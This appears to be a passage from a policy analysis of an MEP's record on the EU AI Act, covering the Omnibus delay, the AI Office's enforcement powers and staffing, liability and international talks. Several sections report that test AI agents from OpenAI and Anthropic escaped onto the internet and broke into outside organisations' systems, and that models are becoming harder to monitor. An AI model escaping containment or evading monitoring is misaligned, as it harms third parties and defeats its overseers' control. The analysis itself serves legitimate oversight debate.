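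The result is weaker than the 2024 Act. Companies now have to take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Most importantly, people applying for jobs, university places or public benefits must wait sixteen more months for the high-risk safeguards, and some systems sold in the meantime may never have to meet them. In the Parliament's June press release on the vote, McNamara described the law as "extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture". That is accurate about the rules on paper, but the high-risk safeguards protect no one until they apply. The nudification ban adds protection, but against a different harm.

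The law does simplify some things. Machinery makers will have one set of AI requirements to follow, and small and medium-sized firms get simplified documentation. But a large firm selling hiring software will have nearly the same duties in December 2027 as it would have had in August 2026, so the Omnibus has mostly given it more time. The law also falls short of McNamara's demand for evidence, since the Commission proposed it without an impact assessment, as he complained.

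On balance, the law meets McNamara's test for most of the Act's content, but the delay is too long to meet it unless the extra time produces the standards. The law's recitals call on the Commission to have the standards and other support ready "in due time", but the fixed dates apply even if they aren't. If the standards are late again, companies can make the same case for postponement in 2027 that McNamara accepted in 2026, and the loss of momentum he warned about will be harder to avoid.

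## Whether the AI Office and the Act can govern the most advanced models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to compel providers of general-purpose models to cooperate. In July 2025, McNamara and Benifei said that the code of practice would be worth only as much as its enforcement.

### What the AI Office can do

The Office's powers escalate in four steps, most of which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out article by article:

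1. The Office can require a provider to hand over documents and information, such as its reports on a model's risks (Article 91).
2. If that is not enough, or if the Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and ask for access to the model, including its source code (Article 92).
3. It can require the provider to meet its obligations or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Article 93).
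4. The Commission can fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% of turnover would be more than €9 billion. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for withholding information or access as for breaking the rules themselves, although Christoph gives a lower maximum for withholding.

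Many cases may end without a fine. Before demanding access or corrective measures, the Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. Binding commitments could change how a company tests its models sooner than a fine would, if they are specific enough to check.

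A fine takes longer because the Commission must first open proceedings, give the provider access to its file and let the provider reply in writing to the preliminary findings. These rules, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, have been in force since 10 August.

### What it has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen confirmed the requests to the news site Euractiv, which reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

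By then the Office had a more urgent problem, because AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had reached the internet during the summer and broken into the systems of outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson said the questions to the two companies covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

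The European Commission says the 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how far people can still monitor models, and AI that improves itself.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September another spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had pointed out that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

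The Office has publicly used only the first of its four powers, but four months is a short time. The Commission began enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms in 2023 and opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Whether it has enough people

McNamara's main request for the Office has been adequate resources, which he and Kokalari called for in their draft of February 2026. In the position it adopted in March, the Parliament also asked for enough staff with "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies", according to its summary. The final law requires the Commission to give the Office adequate staff, money and technical means to do its work effectively and within a reasonable time. The law does not specify how much is adequate, and new posts still depend on the EU's annual budget. The Parliament and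 the Council decide that budget, so the Parliament will share responsibility if the Office stays short of staff.

The same law gave the Office more to do. It now has exclusive competence over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when one company, or companies in the same group, made both. If OpenAI sold recruitment software built on its own model, for example, the AI Office would supervise it. If an unrelated firm built the same software on the same model, a national authority would. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, lists the exceptions, which stay with national authorities:

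- AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery
- AI used in critical infrastructure
- certain systems that law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions provide

The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, although their risk assessments under the Digital Services Act come first. For the systems in its remit, it has the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspections. McNamara wrote in July that the law had streamlined governance through "a reinforced AI Office". He is right about the Office's legal powers, but whether its capacity has also been reinforced depends on staffing.

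The published staff figures look inconsistent because they count different things. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament in June that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that a Commission official gave a total of 145 the following month, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, which fits the compliance team alone. Since evaluating models is also part of enforcement, it seems fairer to include the safety team, for a total of 72. The rest of the Office does other work, such as promoting AI innovation.

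The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, subject to the 2027 budget. If all 38 went to these two teams, the teams would have 110 people. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A member of the Parliament wrote in the European Business Review that they wanted more than 200 people in two of the Office's units, the number Virkkunen had promised for enforcing the Digital Services Act.

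Touzet thinks the Office should concentrate the staff it has on the few providers with the most capable models, and should not wait for a major incident. This is a sensible response to the staff shortage because only a small number of companies make models with systemic risk, those companies have to pay for their own testing, and the Office can bring in outside experts.

But the approach works better for reading companies' reports than for checking them. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and two other groups pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models performed in evaluations. Verification takes specialists, and Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the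 most advanced models. The Office also can't concentrate entirely on a handful of companies, because the Omnibus has made it responsible for many ordinary products.

### Whether the rules reach inside the lab

At the IAPP retreat in mid-2025, McNamara said policymakers are left to regulate what is "being deployed in the public space", a distinction that the summer's incidents have since tested. "What people do in the privacy of their own labs is a different matter," he said, in remarks that Duball reported. He thought companies' own rules and boards come into play there, along with their relationships with states. Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, disagreed on the same panel, saying he "can't accept" self-regulation because AI is so closely bound up with fundamental rights.

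McNamara draws the line close to where the Act does. Article 2 excludes from the Act research, testing and development on an AI model before the provider places it on the market. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as trials of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a closed test hardly fits that definition.

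Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the two companies' incidents, since both happened during testing. But a provider's duties on systemic risk under Article 55 extend to a model's development. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale in the EU when the companies tested them, since it would then be harder to call the tests research before release.

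The code of practice covers more of what happens inside the lab. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also agree to send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks before release. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted that the Office has a legitimate interest in some of what happens in their labs. But the code cannot widen the Act's scope, so if the research exclusion covers an incident, the Commission cannot fine a company merely for breaking a promise in the code.

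McNamara's distinction, then, describes the law roughly correctly, but it looks weaker than it did in 2025 as a guide to what the law should cover, because the agents harmed outsiders before anyone had deployed them to the public. He could reply that breaking into someone else's computers is not private, and that criminal law already forbids it. But criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done. Preventing the next escape depends on how securely companies contain the models they test, which is the kind of internal practice he was content to leave to their boards. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers have since called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

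McNamara does not seem to have revised the remark, and he does not return to it in his two 2026 articles on the AI Omnibus. In one of them, *Legislating in the age of AI*, he wrote in the context of nudification apps that technology often moves faster than the law and that this is when parliament "must act, not defer". The argument applies at least as well to agents that escape from tests.

### Whether the Act needs new law

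In April 2026 McNamara said that the EU could update the Act through delegated legislation and would not need a new law soon. He has a point on technical details. The Commission can use delegated acts to change the computing threshold at which it presumes systemic risk, and to update the lists of documents that providers must keep. The Parliament can block such an act but cannot amend it.

Delegated acts, however, cannot change the research exclusion or add to the list of banned practices, which is why McNamara needed the Omnibus to ban nudification apps. They also cannot settle who compensates victims when an AI system causes harm.

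Other lawmakers thought the existing rules were inadequate. On 6 May 2026 the internal market committee debated Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack capabilities. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that the rules could deal with comparable open-source models. She thought developers in China or elsewhere might have such models within six to twelve months. José Cepeda, a Spanish Social Democrat, pointed out that the Act does not cover military systems. Anna Stürgkh, an Austrian member of McNamara's own Renew group, called for "clear rules" to protect hospitals and banks from large-scale attacks.

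The Commission replied that its cybersecurity framework was "designed to be future-proof" and now had to be applied properly. Sioli, the AI Office's director, cited the powers her office would gain in August. In October, after the escapes, Virkkunen likewise called the Act adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

Much of what the critics wanted did not require a new AI Act. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, asked the EU to apply the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital products, sooner. Two weeks later, Renew and three other groups called in plenary for a European strategy on models like Mythos and for investment in European alternatives, Agence Europe reported. McNamara could support these proposals and still oppose reopening the Act. Meeting Cepeda's objection would require amending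 it, because only the legislature can change the military exclusion.

Liability is a harder problem for McNamara's view. The Commission has withdrawn the proposed AI Liability Directive, which its supporters say would have helped people claim compensation when AI systems harm them. Several lawmakers want it back, including Benifei, McNamara's co-chair. Benifei argues that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that proving fault and causation is especially hard when an AI system makes its own decisions. The summer's incidents support his argument, because if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic, the organisations their agents broke into would not get the money.

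Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, answered in plenary that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", as Soares reported. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. The Council's reluctance explains why the proposal failed, but it doesn't show that victims can manage without it. If Benifei is right about the gap, the EU will need a new law, because delegated legislation can't fill it.

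### Talking to China and the United States

The most advanced models come mainly from American and Chinese companies, and the EU can regulate what they sell in Europe more easily than what they do in laboratories elsewhere. International agreements are one way to extend its reach.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has already drawn up a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament approved the EU's joining it, according to FoxxeLabs' *Ireland to Host International AI Summit*. It is unclear what part, if any, McNamara played in that. The convention exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, which makes its exemption narrower than the AI Act's. China has not signed the convention.

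When the Parliament debated global AI governance on 22 October 2026, McNamara said the EU had to start "talking to people that we don't agree with", by which he meant China and those he called "sometimes allies in the United States". Several colleagues were more specific. Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty", modelled on arms control, that would bind the United States and China. Voss wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency and mandatory testing before AI systems go on sale. Kokalari, McNamara's partner on the Omnibus, thought Europe had to lead in developing AI to shape the global rules.

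McNamara's appeal was vaguer than Lagodinsky's or Voss's, since it named the parties to the talks but not what they should agree on. It fits his earlier remark that private labs' relationships with states help to govern what they do internally. On that view, Washington and Beijing have more influence over the leading labs than Brussels does, and the EU would have to work through those governments. Three weeks later the Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).
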